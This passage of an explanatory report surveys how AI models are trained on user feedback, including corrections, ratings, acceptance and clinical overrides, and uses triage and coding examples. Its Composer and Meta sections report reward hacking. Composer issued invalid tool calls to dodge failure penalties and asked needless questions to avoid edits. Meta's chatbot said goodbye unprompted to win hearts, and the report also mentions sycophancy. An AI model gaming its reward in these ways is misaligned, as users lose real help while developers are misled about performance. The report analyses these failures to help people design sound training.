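Suppose the triage tool explains its rating with "fast pulse, possible shock", and the nurse's note serves as *o*. If the note lowers the probability of "shock" from 0.40 to 0.10, the signal for that word is log 0.10 − log 0.40 ≈ −1.39. If it raises the probability of "pulse" from 0.80 to 0.82, the signal is only about +0.02. Training therefore discourages the unsupported diagnosis and leaves the rest of the sentence almost unchanged. A thumbs-down would give every word the same negative score.

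The researchers call the method self-distillation, because the model with the extra information teaches the model without it. In one of their examples, a user asks for a more formal email, and the words "Hey", "Quick" and "Just" receive strongly negative signals. When the user instead asks an unrelated arithmetic question, the signals are close to zero, so the method can often ignore messages that aren't feedback.

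#### What 14,000 conversations changed

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four models on 14,000 WildFeedback conversations, which yielded about 50,000 sets of *x*, *y* and *o*. Each cell shows the score before and after training.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length | IFEval (following exact instructions) | Hard prompts (maths and code) | Creative writing | MMLU-Pro (knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
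| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Olmo3-7B, fine-tuned version | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
| Olmo3-7B, DPO version | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

Qwen3-4B, the smallest model, improved most on AlpacaEval but got worse on hard prompts. The researchers suggest that the method works best when a model can reliably interpret the user's message, and that the signal is less stable in smaller models. Most of the other changes are small.

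WildFeedback keeps only about 3% of WildChat, selected for signs of feedback. When Qwen3-8B was trained on 14,000 randomly chosen conversations instead, it still improved slightly on AlpacaEval (to 50.7) and IFEval (to 84.5), but its score on hard prompts fell from 14.0 to 13.4.

The replies in the logs came from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, so the data was off-policy, meaning the models were rescoring answers they hadn't written. Fine-tuning Qwen3-4B to imitate those replies worked far worse, cutting its AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9.

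The method cannot distinguish a sound correction from a false one. If the nurse had been wrong about the patient but the note had changed the model's prediction in the same way, "shock" would still have received −1.39. A hospital would have to check notes before training on them.

### Different updates for different feedback

One message can contain several kinds of feedback. The nurse might type "the pulse was normal on the second reading, put the vital signs first, and can someone fix the printer?" Rescoring the tool's answer with the whole message would mix a correction, a preference and an unrelated request.

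In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (August 2026) proposed splitting each message into single points and sorting them by their relation to the original task. A point is a "Fix" if every fully valid answer must satisfy it, and a "Spec" if it is compatible with the task but a valid answer need not satisfy it. Everything else is "Null", including unrelated requests and remarks too vague to act on. In the nurse's message, the second reading is a Fix, the order of the vital signs is a Spec, and the point about the printer is Null.

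When Qwen3-8B sorted real users' feedback, only 19.4% of the points were Fixes, 42.9% were Specs and 37.7% were Null. Each kind then has a different effect:

- A Fix changes the model's default behaviour. A set of added weights, the Generalist, learns from it by self-distillation, with a penalty for drifting from the original model.
- A Spec trains a second set, the Specialist. This reads the task and the Generalist's answer, and decides whether to keep the answer or request a specific change.
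- A Null point has no effect.

| Training method | Qwen3-8B | Ministral3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2 | 49.8 |
| Fine-tuning on revised answers | 48.6 | 49.3 |
| DPO | 47.8 | 48.4 |
| Self-distillation on the whole message | 49.6 | 48.7 |
| Separate updates | 55.9 | 53.2 |

These are average scores on MemoryBench, a test of learning from simulated users' feedback. The new method's lead over fine-tuning and DPO may be exaggerated, because Li and colleagues trained those two with a learning rate 25 times as high as their own method's, and too high a rate can damage a model. This problem doesn't apply to self-distillation, which used a lower rate than their method and still gained almost nothing.

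With real feedback, the method raised Ministral3-14B's IFEval score from about 65.9 to 69.7. When the researchers sent Fixes and Specs through the same update, the score was 67.6. The Specialist also had to learn when to do nothing. Without examples of answers to keep, it interfered with good ones, and the score fell to 57.6, well below the untrained model's.

Li and colleagues also measured how realistic simulated feedback is. Another language model judged the first piece of feedback on each task fully usable (relevant, specific, actionable and informative about the fault) in 97.0% of simulated cases but only 50.4% of real ones. The results above from simulated editors are therefore probably better than a hospital or company would get from its own users.

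### Does the content of feedback help?

The most direct test of whether a complaint's content is useful beyond its polarity had mixed results. Liu and colleagues took requests that had drawn complaints and had GPT-4o-mini answer each one twice, once from the request alone and once with the original answer and the complaint as well. They fine-tuned two older 7-billion-parameter models on 20,000 of these answers at a time. For comparison, they also trained on new answers to random requests, and tested a method that uses only polarity, encouraging praised replies and discouraging criticised ones.

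The table gives the results for WildChat. MT-Bench has 80 fairly short questions with follow-ups, and WildBench has longer and more complex requests.

| Training data | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Polarity only | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
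| New answers to requests that drew complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Answers to those requests, written using the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the complaint gave the best results on the short questions but much worse results on the long requests. With the LMSYS conversations, it raised Vicuna's MT-Bench score slightly and made no difference to Mistral's, but it lowered both models' scores on WildBench. The gains over the untrained models came largely from GPT-4o-mini, which produced better writing than either of them.

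Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already state clearly what the user wants, and that a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes may follow clear instructions less closely. The training examples would encourage such guessing. The user in the earlier example didn't say at first that they wanted vegan pasta, but the new record would pair that first request with a vegan recipe.

#### The objection: the judges are biased

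In September 2026, Don-Yehiya and colleagues argued that feedback is useful and that automated judges hide its benefits. They had models revise faulty answers with and without the user's feedback, and a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, checked whether each revision resolved the user's complaint. On 1,000 cases from real conversations, feedback raised the share of complaints resolved from 70% to 89% for a large model (Gemini 3 Flash) and from 26% to 53% for a small one (Qwen3-8B).

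They then had Gemini 3.1 Pro compare the two revisions without seeing the feedback, as in a typical benchmark. For the large model, it preferred the revision made without feedback in 55.4% of cases and the one made with feedback in 32.5%. Even when only the revision made with feedback had resolved the issue, Gemini chose it in 34% of cases for the large model and 54% for the small one.

The researchers give two reasons. Revisions made without feedback contained more style changes, such as tidier formatting, which the judge seemed to like. When judging, models also tend to miss the errors they can't fix when writing. When Gemini 3 Flash judged revisions by the smaller model, it picked the corrected version 87.7% of the time for errors it could fix by itself, but 72.2% of the time for errors it could fix only with feedback.

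More detailed feedback helped more. In a test with errors that the researchers had planted, explaining how to fix the error raised the small model's success rate by 31.6 percentage points, compared with 16.7 points for pointing out the problem and 10.3 points for saying only that the answer was wrong. The large model's gains were about 9, 6 and 3 points, respectively.

#### How strong the evidence is

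The figures for real conversations are less certain than they look. When people checked a sample of Gemini's verdicts on whether an issue was resolved, they agreed with it strongly on planted errors (a kappa of 0.81) but weakly on real conversations (0.24). Real conversations also have no reference answer, and a revision can do what the user asked and still be wrong. Checking whether the model addressed the feedback also favours the version that saw the feedback.

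The weak agreement also affects the evidence of bias, because the researchers used the same verdicts to pick the cases in which only one revision had resolved the issue. If some of those verdicts were wrong, the judge may have been right to prefer the other revision. The planted errors provide better evidence. With these, the judge chose the large model's corrected answer over the uncorrected one in only 54.6% of cases.

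The findings also don't directly contradict Liu and colleagues' training results. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested whether feedback helps a model revise one answer. They expect the benefit to carry over to training but didn't show that it does. Biased judging is a good explanation for another of Liu and colleagues' results. When a reward model compared GPT-4o-mini's two answers directly, it preferred the one written with the complaint only 19% of the time, or 48% if it could see the complaint. But GPT-4 scored both MT-Bench and WildBench, so a general bias against feedback would not explain why the scores rose on one and fell on the other.

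A more likely explanation is that Liu and colleagues trained on every complaint, including those that applied to only one user. The loss that Li and colleagues saw when they merged Fixes and Specs also supports this explanation. Researchers could test it by repeating the training with only generally valid complaints and having experts grade the results. So far, the evidence shows that feedback often helps a model correct the answer it addresses, and that training on feedback can either improve or worsen later answers.

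Developers of decision-support tools should avoid relying on a general-purpose AI judge to approve an update. If nurses report that a tool ignores repeat pulse readings, for example, developers should test the new version on past cases that have repeat readings and known outcomes.

### Corrections for everyone and corrections for one user

Don-Yehiya and colleagues removed personal complaints before their test on real conversations, using the filter described in the first section. The filter used a language model to judge whether the feedback would help other users with the same question, and 47.9% of cases passed. Feedback about factual errors, faulty logic, safety problems or missing crucial information counted as general, while matters of taste and facts about the user's own situation counted as personal. The person who checked a sample of 165 decisions rejected only 7.3% and lacked the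 knowledge to judge another 6.7%.

The question's wording affects the result. Li and colleagues asked whether every valid answer must satisfy a point, a stricter test than asking whether the point would help other users, and only about a fifth passed. They also counted each point in a message separately and included unrelated requests, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. For a tool that gives medical advice, the stricter question is a safer way to decide what should change the default.

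Triage has more than two levels of generality, because a correction can also apply to a single patient or a whole department.

| What the nurse types | Whom it applies to | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|
| "That pulse reading is from the previous patient" | This patient | Correct the record and don't train on the rating |
| "Put the vital signs first" | This nurse | Store a personal instruction |
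| "We send ankle injuries straight to X-ray" | This department | Store an instruction for the department |
| "A fast pulse after exercise needs a second reading" | Everyone | Have an expert check it, then make an example or a pair |

A developer can classify most corrections with two tests. If another nurse treating the same patient would disagree with the correction, it probably reflects the first nurse's own preference. If the correction would be wrong for another patient with the same recorded data, the nurse had information that the tool lacked, and the developer should add that information to the input or leave the case out of the training data.

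When it is unclear how widely a correction should apply, starting with the narrowest plausible scope is safer. This may delay an improvement for other users, but applying one nurse's personal correction to everyone makes the tool worse for them. Developers can widen the scope later if several nurses independently make the same correction.

Training can also build a user's personal preferences into a model's weights. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on messages from a simulated user who liked short, casual answers. After 50 exchanges, a judge preferred its answers to the original model's more than 85% of the time, and after 200, more than 95%. When the simulated user's preferences reversed, the model soon adapted. Training worked as well as describing the preferences in the prompt, and sometimes better. But each user would need a separate set of weights, and nobody could read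 them to see what the model had learned. For a tool that several nurses share, a written instruction is easier to control because they can inspect and delete it.

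## Training on ratings and acceptance

A heart or a rejected suggestion carries no explanation, so a developer can use it only as a reward or a penalty. Users produce these signals in great numbers, though, and both Cursor and Meta have trained models on them. Each time, training taught the model to do less. Cursor's Tab made fewer suggestions, its programming model Composer made fewer edits, and Meta's chatbot asked fewer questions. Cursor wanted the first change. The other two were reward hacking, which means raising the reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. (Cursor now goes by the name Grok Build, as Bonifacic reports in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).)

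### Tab and the acceptance threshold

An unwanted suggestion interrupts a programmer, so Cursor wanted Tab to show nothing when a suggestion was likely to be wrong. One solution is a filter that hides suggestions the user is unlikely to accept. GitHub Copilot, a rival assistant, had one in 2022, according to Jackson and colleagues. It estimated the chance of acceptance from 11 features, including the programming language and the user's reaction to the previous suggestion, and hid any suggestion below 15%. Cursor instead trained Tab itself to hold back suggestions, using the reward given in the first section: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing.

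The 25% threshold is one case of a general rule. If an acceptance earns *a*, a rejection costs *b* and the chance of acceptance is *p*, a suggestion's expected reward is

*pa* − (1 − *p*)*b*,

which is above zero only when *p* > *b*/(*a* + *b*). Here that is 0.25/(0.75 + 0.25), or 25%. At a 40% chance of acceptance, showing the suggestion earns 0.40 × 0.75 − 0.60 × 0.25 = +0.15 on average, so Tab should show it. At 20%, it earns 0.20 × 0.75 − 0.80 × 0.25 = −0.05, and silence is better. Only the ratio of the two numbers matters for the threshold. Rewards of 3 and −1 would also put it at 25%, while 0.9 and −0.1 would lower it to 10%.

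Training makes Tab less likely to suggest anything in situations where suggestions have lost reward, so Tab never has to output an estimate of *p*. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated because it also accounts for a suggestion's length and the possibility of jumping elsewhere in the code to make more suggestions.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the one before, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Programmers therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and saw fewer that they didn't want. If the old acceptance rate had been 30%, for example, rejections would have fallen from 70 to about 49 for every 100 suggestions the old model made. Developers should report the number of accepted suggestions as well as the acceptance rate, because a model can raise its rate just by making fewer suggestions in hard cases.

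Developers can also use acceptance to measure progress without using it as the reward. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a code-completion model for programmers at the Chinese company Tencent on the code that users finally left in place. Their software records the text before and after the cursor, waits until the programmer moves on, and then takes whatever is between the two. A language model trims this to a piece short enough for a user to check in seconds. Acceptance rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Echo can learn what the programmer typed in place of a rejected suggestion, much like the methods that learn from edits, whereas Tab learns only that the suggestion was unwanted.

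### Why the reactions have to be fresh

Suppose that yesterday's Tab often suggested importing the wrong code library, and that this morning's update nearly eliminated the error. Training again on yesterday's rejections would keep penalizing a mistake the model now rarely makes, and might suppress correct imports as well. Yesterday's data also contains no user reactions to what the new version suggests instead.

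Jackson and colleagues, writing about Composer, add that training needs large batches of reactions because even fresh ones are so noisy. Older data would also make training more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

Meta has measured the benefit of fresh data, though in a different kind of product. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta trained one copy of the same starting model on conversations with the latest version and another on conversations with earlier versions. In a live comparison, the first copy raised use per active user by 10.6% more than the second, and a measure of how regularly people used it by 1.6% more. The experiment varied the age of the conversations the model had to continue, not the age of the users' reactions, and more use doesn't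 necessarily mean better answers. It is still good evidence that a model learns most from the situations it currently gets into.

### Composer and its two reward hacks

Composer reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps. Developers usually train such models in simulated programming environments, which can reproduce the computer closely but not the person directing the work. Cursor therefore trains on interactions with real users.

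Before each release in Composer's five-hour cycle, Cursor runs a set of tests on the candidate, including its own CursorBench. In a live comparison for Composer 1.5, the new version's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. The new version also responded 10.3% faster, which may partly explain the drop in dissatisfaction. Cursor published no margins of error for these figures.

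The first reward hack involved tool calls, the commands Composer uses to read a file or run a program. Cursor had been discarding every example that contained an invalid call. Composer began making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the penalty for failing.

For example, suppose success earns 1 and failure −1, and Composer fails 80% of the time on some kind of task. A normal attempt then earns 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, so training makes normal attempts less probable. The probabilities of all possible outputs must add up to one, so an output that is never penalized becomes more probable, even if it never earns anything. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls and counting them as negative examples.

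The second hack was harder to spot because the behaviour is often desirable. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user a clarifying question. A good programmer does this when a request is ambiguous, but the reward still didn't favour editing once the request was clear. Without intervention, the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the editing rate, but did not publish the new formula.

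Both hacks exploited an outcome that carried no penalty. Tab also earns 0 when it makes no suggestion, but its designers had worked out when that should be the better choice, and a suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance has a higher expected reward. Anyone who designs such a reward should list every way the model can avoid being scored and check that each earns less than acting when the model should act.

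Jackson and colleagues argue that hacks are harder to get away with in live training than in simulated training. In a simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score, whereas real users notice that their work isn't getting done, so each hack serves as a bug report. This is plausible for programmers, who soon find out whether their code works. But the argument depends on the reward capturing what users want, and the needless questions showed up in a chart of editing rates, not as a fall in the reward.

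Composer's users now react within about an hour of an edit. If a model works alone for several hours, they will react less often but will judge finished work. A single verdict on a long task doesn't reliably show which step went wrong, so Cursor now also adds written hints at the faulty step during training, according to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*.

### Meta's Love reaction

Meta wanted a signal that was common enough to train on, clearly positive or negative, and linked to long-term satisfaction. Han and colleagues compared the heart (or "Love reaction"), the thumbs-up and the thumbs-down. They checked whether new users who gave each one more often on their first day were more likely to be active 8 to 14 days later. A rise of 10 percentage points in the share of replies that received a heart was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active. The same rise was associated with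 5% higher odds for thumbs-up and 7% lower odds for thumbs-down.

The comparison adjusted for how heavily people used the chatbot on the first day, but it can't show that hearts make people return. People who like the chatbot may both send hearts and return. A rise of 10 points is also very large for a reaction that only about 0.1% of messages receive.

#### The reward model

The researchers trained the reward model on a million examples, each with up to ten turns of conversation. They raised the share of examples with hearts to 10%, because at the natural rate the model would have had little to learn from. They counted every reply without a heart as a negative. About 85% of the time, the finished model scored a reply that had received a heart higher than one that hadn't.

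The reward model also had to compare two answers to the same question, although the hearts came from unrelated conversations. To test whether a model could learn to do this from single answers, the researchers took existing preference pairs and deleted one answer from each. A reward model trained on these single answers was only about 3% less accurate at choosing between two answers than one trained on the full pairs.

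The reward model's scores also predicted how real users would react. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the average score on 10,000 fixed prompts correlated at 0.95 with the change in the rate of hearts among real users. Meta could therefore use the score to block a release that users would like less. But nobody had trained those ten versions to raise the score. Optimising for a score is a harder test, because training favours any reply that scores well, even for the wrong reasons.

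#### What the extra hearts cost

Han and colleagues then trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in the weight of the Love reward, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in all three. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight of Love reward | Change in hearts | Helpfulness score | Safety violations in tests | Needless refusals in tests | Replies containing "bye" |
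|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 14.9% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 13.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 14.6% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose from about 1,000 per million replies to 1,097 in one case and 1,280 in the other. The smaller gain is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7 to 187 extra hearts per million. The larger gain came with a 16% drop in the helpfulness score.

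The farewells came from the training data. People often send a heart as they leave, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The chatbot learned to say goodbye whether or not the user was leaving. In one example, a user said hello and the chatbot replied that it had been nice chatting. In another, the most heavily trained version answered several turns of gibberish with repeated farewells. Both versions trained for hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

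How Meta combined the rewards probably contributed. Each reward had its own set of prompts, so a reply to a Love prompt gained nothing from being helpful. The weights set how much each kind of training counted overall, and raising the Love weight to 0.3 cut helpfulness's share of the total weight from 70% to 54%. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when a reply also has a high helpfulness score. A farewell could then earn the reward at the end of a conversation but not in reply to a greeting.

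The reward model was also poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, although users often gave hearts to answers they believed were correct. The researchers concluded that the model was probably useful only for improving tone and style.

#### Meta's later, narrower use of reactions

By March 2026, another team at Meta had decided against such direct training. Nie and colleagues tried reward models for hearts, thumbs, written feedback and whether the user replied within ten minutes, and judged models of this kind "unsuitable for direct optimization in online RL". They found four biases:

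- Users seldom give a thumbs-up to a clarifying question, only to the answer that follows, so the reward model came to prefer long answers to useful questions.
- Users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. Training on this encourages sycophancy, the fault that led OpenAI to withdraw an update to its GPT-4o model in 2025.
- Some uses, such as romantic role-play, have a different balance of positive and negative reactions from others, such as making images. A reward model can score well by recognising the use and ignoring the quality of the reply.
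- The reward models gave too much weight to how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation.

The team kept two of the signals, thumbs-up and continued conversation, to help rank the chat model's replies to a prompt and pick examples for fine-tuning. The main reward comes from trained annotators who compare replies.

A model can be overtrained even on annotators' preferences. Before releasing version 12, the team used two reward models to compare its replies with the previous version's. The one trained on users' conversations scored the new replies higher 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50% to 65%, while the one trained on internal conversations scored them higher only 43.7% of the time. Version 12 reduced usage per active user by 2.9%. The team now treats a rate above 65%, or a wide gap between the two models, as a warning. The 65% limit is based on a handful of one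 product's releases, so other developers would have to find their own.

### What silence means

Most users don't react at all, and the reward depends heavily on how developers treat them. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, separate two things that have to happen before a positive reaction appears: the user likes the answer, and the user bothers to act. If *L* is the chance that the user likes it and *r* is the chance that this user would act, then

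chance of a reaction = *L* × *r*,

and the chance that a silent user liked the answer is *L*(1 − *r*)/(1 − *Lr*).

Suppose 80% of users like an answer, and only they react to it. If half of them copy it into a document, a user who didn't copy it still has a 67% chance of having liked it (0.4/0.6). If only 1% of them send a heart, a user who didn't send one has about an 80% chance (0.792/0.992), almost the same as for all users. Silence is therefore only weak evidence of dislike, and almost no evidence when users rarely react. Meta nevertheless labelled every reply without a heart as a negative when training its reward model.

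The formula also helps explain the farewells. A model can get more reactions by raising *L*, which means giving better answers, or by raising *r*, which means writing the kind of message that people react to, such as a goodbye.

Wang and colleagues train one model to estimate *L* and another to estimate *r*, and use only the first as the reward. They prove that the result is unbiased if the estimated chances that a silent user was pleased, or would have acted, are correct. This is a large assumption because the log records only the product of *L* and *r*. They tested the method on user reactions simulated from existing ratings, so it still needs a trial with real reactions.

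### Comparing the designs

| | Tab | Composer | Love reward | Chat characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | Pressing Tab | Users' responses to its work | Heart | Mainly annotators' comparisons |
| No reaction | Rejection | An edit left in place counts as a success in live tests | Same as dislike | No reply in ten minutes counts against the message |
| Weight of users' signals | Main reward | Unpublished | 0.1 or 0.3, beside 0.7 and 0.3 | Used only to rank candidate replies |
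| Time per version | 1.5 to 2 hours | About 5 hours | 1 to 2 days of training | About a month |

Treating silence as rejection is most reasonable for Tab. The suggestion appears at the cursor, accepting it takes one key, and a programmer who keeps typing has usually seen it. A heart, by contrast, requires a long press on a message and serves no purpose in the user's work. The best signals come from things users need to do anyway, and they improve if the software waits to see whether the user keeps the result.

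Meta's results favour starting with a low weight. A Love weight of 0.1 gained about a third as many extra hearts as 0.3 and reduced helpfulness by about a quarter as much. For requirements that no amount of approval should outweigh, a minimum score for helpfulness or safety is better still, because with any fixed weight, enough predicted hearts can make up for a worse answer.

Frequent updates keep the training data current, but they leave less time to notice a slow change such as the decline in Composer's edits. A five-hour cycle needs tests before release and continuous monitoring of ordinary behaviour, including how often the model edits, asks questions, refuses or says goodbye.

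### Medical and legal advice

A programmer can often run suggested code and find out within minutes whether it works. But a doctor may accept a wrong dose that harms the patient days later, and a lawyer may accept a faulty clause that nobody examines until there is a dispute. In such cases, acceptance mostly measures how convincing the advice was. Whether an edit stays in place is a more careful signal, but it is also weaker in these fields, because a mistaken diagnosis can stay in a patient's record for years.

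Tab's threshold would also be dangerous in a warning system. Tab scores 0 for silence because the programmer can simply type the code, but a missed drug interaction may be fatal. Suppose a needed warning scores 0.75, an unneeded one scores −0.25, and silence scores −9 when a warning was needed. If *d* is the chance that the warning is needed, showing it is better when *d* − 0.25 > −9*d*, or when *d* exceeds 2.5%. The hospital has to estimate *d* from outcomes or expert review. If the hospital instead used the doctors' acceptance rate with Tab's original numbers, the system would learn to hide any type of warning that doctors accept less than a quarter of the time, even if those warnings saved many lives.

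Hospitals also have far less data. A triage tool that rates 300 patients a day collects about 110,000 reactions a year, while Tab handles over 400 million requests a day. Each hourly update would train on about a dozen noisy reactions, long before anyone knew what had happened to the patients.

Like emotional cues, ratings and acceptance can still help developers choose between wordings of the same warning. They can also help developers find problems to investigate. In a talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026), the speaker separates an outer loop, in which users' feedback helps developers choose new tests and harder training tasks, from an inner loop, in which the model trains on those tasks with rewards designed for them. Similarly, if nurses at a hospital kept rejecting the tool's ratings for patients with a fast pulse, experts could review those cases against the outcomes, and the tool could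 train on the experts' conclusions.

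## Why recorded corrections differ from the right answer

Having experts check what users reject takes time and money, and it is worthwhile only if users' own corrections are a poor guide to the right answer. They often are, even when no one misreports deliberately, because users make mistakes, most don't respond, and those who do have usually seen the tool's answer first.

### Honest mistakes

Suppose a triage tool gets 10% of its ratings wrong, and nurses flag 60% of the wrong ratings and 5% of the right ones. Out of 1,000 ratings:

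| | Nurse flags it | Nurse doesn't flag it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool wrong (100) | 60 | 40 |
| Tool right (900) | 45 | 855 |

Only 60 of the 105 flags (57%) point to a real error, so training on all of them would teach the tool 45 mistakes along with 60 valid corrections.

Flags also become less reliable as the tool improves. If the tool were wrong only 2% of the time and the nurses behaved as before, they would flag 12 wrong ratings and 49 right ones, so four flags in five would be mistaken. A training process that helped a poor tool could therefore damage a good one. Large neural networks are especially vulnerable because they can memorise even random labels, as *AQuA* (2023), a benchmark for methods of finding label errors, points out. Wrong labels in the test set can also lead a developer to release the worse of two versions.

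One remedy is to have a second nurse judge each flagged case independently. If this nurse has the same error rates as the first, they will confirm 36 of the 60 real errors and about two of the 45 false ones. About 94% of the flags that both nurses agree on are then correct, but the developer loses the other 24 real errors. The gain is smaller if the nurses tend to make the same mistakes, for example because both see the same misleading pulse reading.

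Another remedy is to give reliable people more weight. If people answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each is right with probability *p* whichever answer is correct, the best weight for each vote is log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). A specialist who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and a nurse who is right 70% of the time gets 0.85. The specialist outvotes two such nurses (1.69) but not three (2.54). The developer should estimate *p* from cases with known answers, because estimating it from agreement with the tool would give the most weight to people who never question it.

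#### Overrides that reflect a lack of skill

*Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) proposes a version of this weighting for clinicians. In its example, a tool recommends starting a heart failure drug. An experienced doctor checks the patient's kidney function and accepts. A nurse practitioner who has never started the drug refers the patient to a cardiologist instead. A third clinician, who accepts 95% of all recommendations, also accepts this one. A simple count gives two votes for the drug and one against, although only the experienced doctor's response gives much evidence about whether the drug is right for this patient.

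In their model, the probability that a clinician prefers an alternative *a*′ to the recommendation *r* is

σ( β(κ) · [*R*(*a*′) − *R*(*r*)] ), with β(κ) = β₀ + β₁κ.

*R* is the true value of each action, and κ is the clinician's skill in that area, from 0 to 1. For example, suppose β₀ = 0.5, β₁ = 2.5, and the alternative's true value is 1 higher than the recommended action's. A clinician with full skill then chooses the alternative 95% of the time, and one with no skill chooses it 62% of the time. An override by the skilled clinician is therefore much stronger evidence against the recommendation.

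Singh and colleagues warn that without such weighting, training can suppress advice that is correct but difficult to carry out. If 35 of 50 doctors avoid a drug because they are unsure how to start it, the tool learns to stop recommending it, even though the doctors needed help using it. The idea is sensible, but they have not yet published results. Clinicians don't label their overrides "I lack the skill", so software would have to infer this. A developer could also too easily dismiss valid criticism as incompetence.

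### When experts disagree

Weighting works only if someone can establish a right answer. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) examined 50 knee X-rays from a public research collection. Knee osteoarthritis is graded from 0 (none) to 4 (severe), and they treated grade 1 as uncertain. The collection's labels put 25 knees at grade 0 and 25 at grades 2 to 4. A radiologist and two trainees graded the images without seeing those labels. Their agreement (kappa) was only 0.18 on the full scale and 0.38 on a two-way classification. After discussing their disagreements, they placed 23 of the 50 images at grade 1 and moved five of the knees labeled grade 0 to grade 2 or above.

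The new labels changed the result of an experiment in which 51 secondary-school students had judged the images with and without a deliberately imperfect AI assistant. The assistant raised their accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3% when measured against the collection's labels. Against the panel's labels, on the 27 images with a definite grade, accuracy rose from 78.4% to 80.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. The assistant had learned from the same collection, so students who copied its mistakes could score points when the collection's labels contained the same mistakes.

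The panel may also be wrong. It gave higher grades on average than the collection's graders, perhaps because it used a different standard. A real gain is also harder to detect with 27 images than with 50. When experts are this divided, a developer can use the split itself as the label, such as "two of three said yes", so that the model learns to be uncertain where the experts disagree.

### Who responds, and to what

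Some people correct a tool more than others. One radiologist whom Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong interviewed said that newly graduated doctors are more likely to trust AI outputs without question. If so, a hospital would receive fewer corrections about these doctors' patients, even if the tool was wrong just as often. Staff also respond less when they are busy, and chatbot users complain far more than they praise.

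Records are also uneven because clinicians document only what they notice and test. *Observed, Curated, Reused* (2026) warns that a finding nobody looked for can become indistinguishable from one a doctor looked for and ruled out. An unchanged triage rating has the same weakness, since the nurse may never have checked it.

#### Weighting by the chance of a response

Developers can correct for some of this by giving more weight to people who seldom respond. In this invented example, the tool does worse at night, when nurses have less time to review its ratings.

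| | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 800 | 200 |
| Wrong ratings | 40 | 40 |
| Share that nurses review | 20% | 5% |
| Reviews received | 160 | 10 |
| Errors reported | 8 | 2 |

The true error rate is 80 in 1,000, or 8%, but only 10 of the 170 reviews report an error, which is 5.9%. To correct this, the developer weights each review by 1 divided by the probability that it took place. A daytime review then counts 1/0.20 = 5 times and a night review 1/0.05 = 20 times. The 8 daytime and 2 night error reports now give 8 × 5 + 2 × 20 = 80 errors in 1,000 ratings, which matches the true rate. The estimate is fragile, because one more error report at night would raise it from 8% to 10%.

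*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives two conditions for exact estimates from incomplete labels of this kind. First, among cases that look the same in the recorded data, whether a label is missing must be unrelated to what the label would have been. Second, every kind of case must have some chance of getting a label. If night nurses never respond, for example, reweighting the recorded labels cannot make up for the missing ones.

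The first condition is harder to meet. Suppose night nurses review 20% of the wrong ratings but only 1.25% of the right ones, because errors annoy them. The hospital still receives 10 night reviews, but eight of them now report errors. The weighted estimate becomes 40 + 8 × 20 = 200 errors, or 20%, although the true rate is still 8%. The log would look the same if the tool were wrong 20% of the time. Without any assumption about why nurses respond, the 830 ratings that nobody reviewed could all be right or all be wrong, so the error rate in the original example could be anywhere between 1% and 84%.

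Asking nurses about randomly chosen ratings is better than adjusting afterwards, because the hospital then knows each rating's chance of being selected. When nurses skip the request, the hospital again doesn't know how likely each rating was to be included, so a short question that nearly everyone answers is better than a detailed one that few answer.

### How advice shapes the correction

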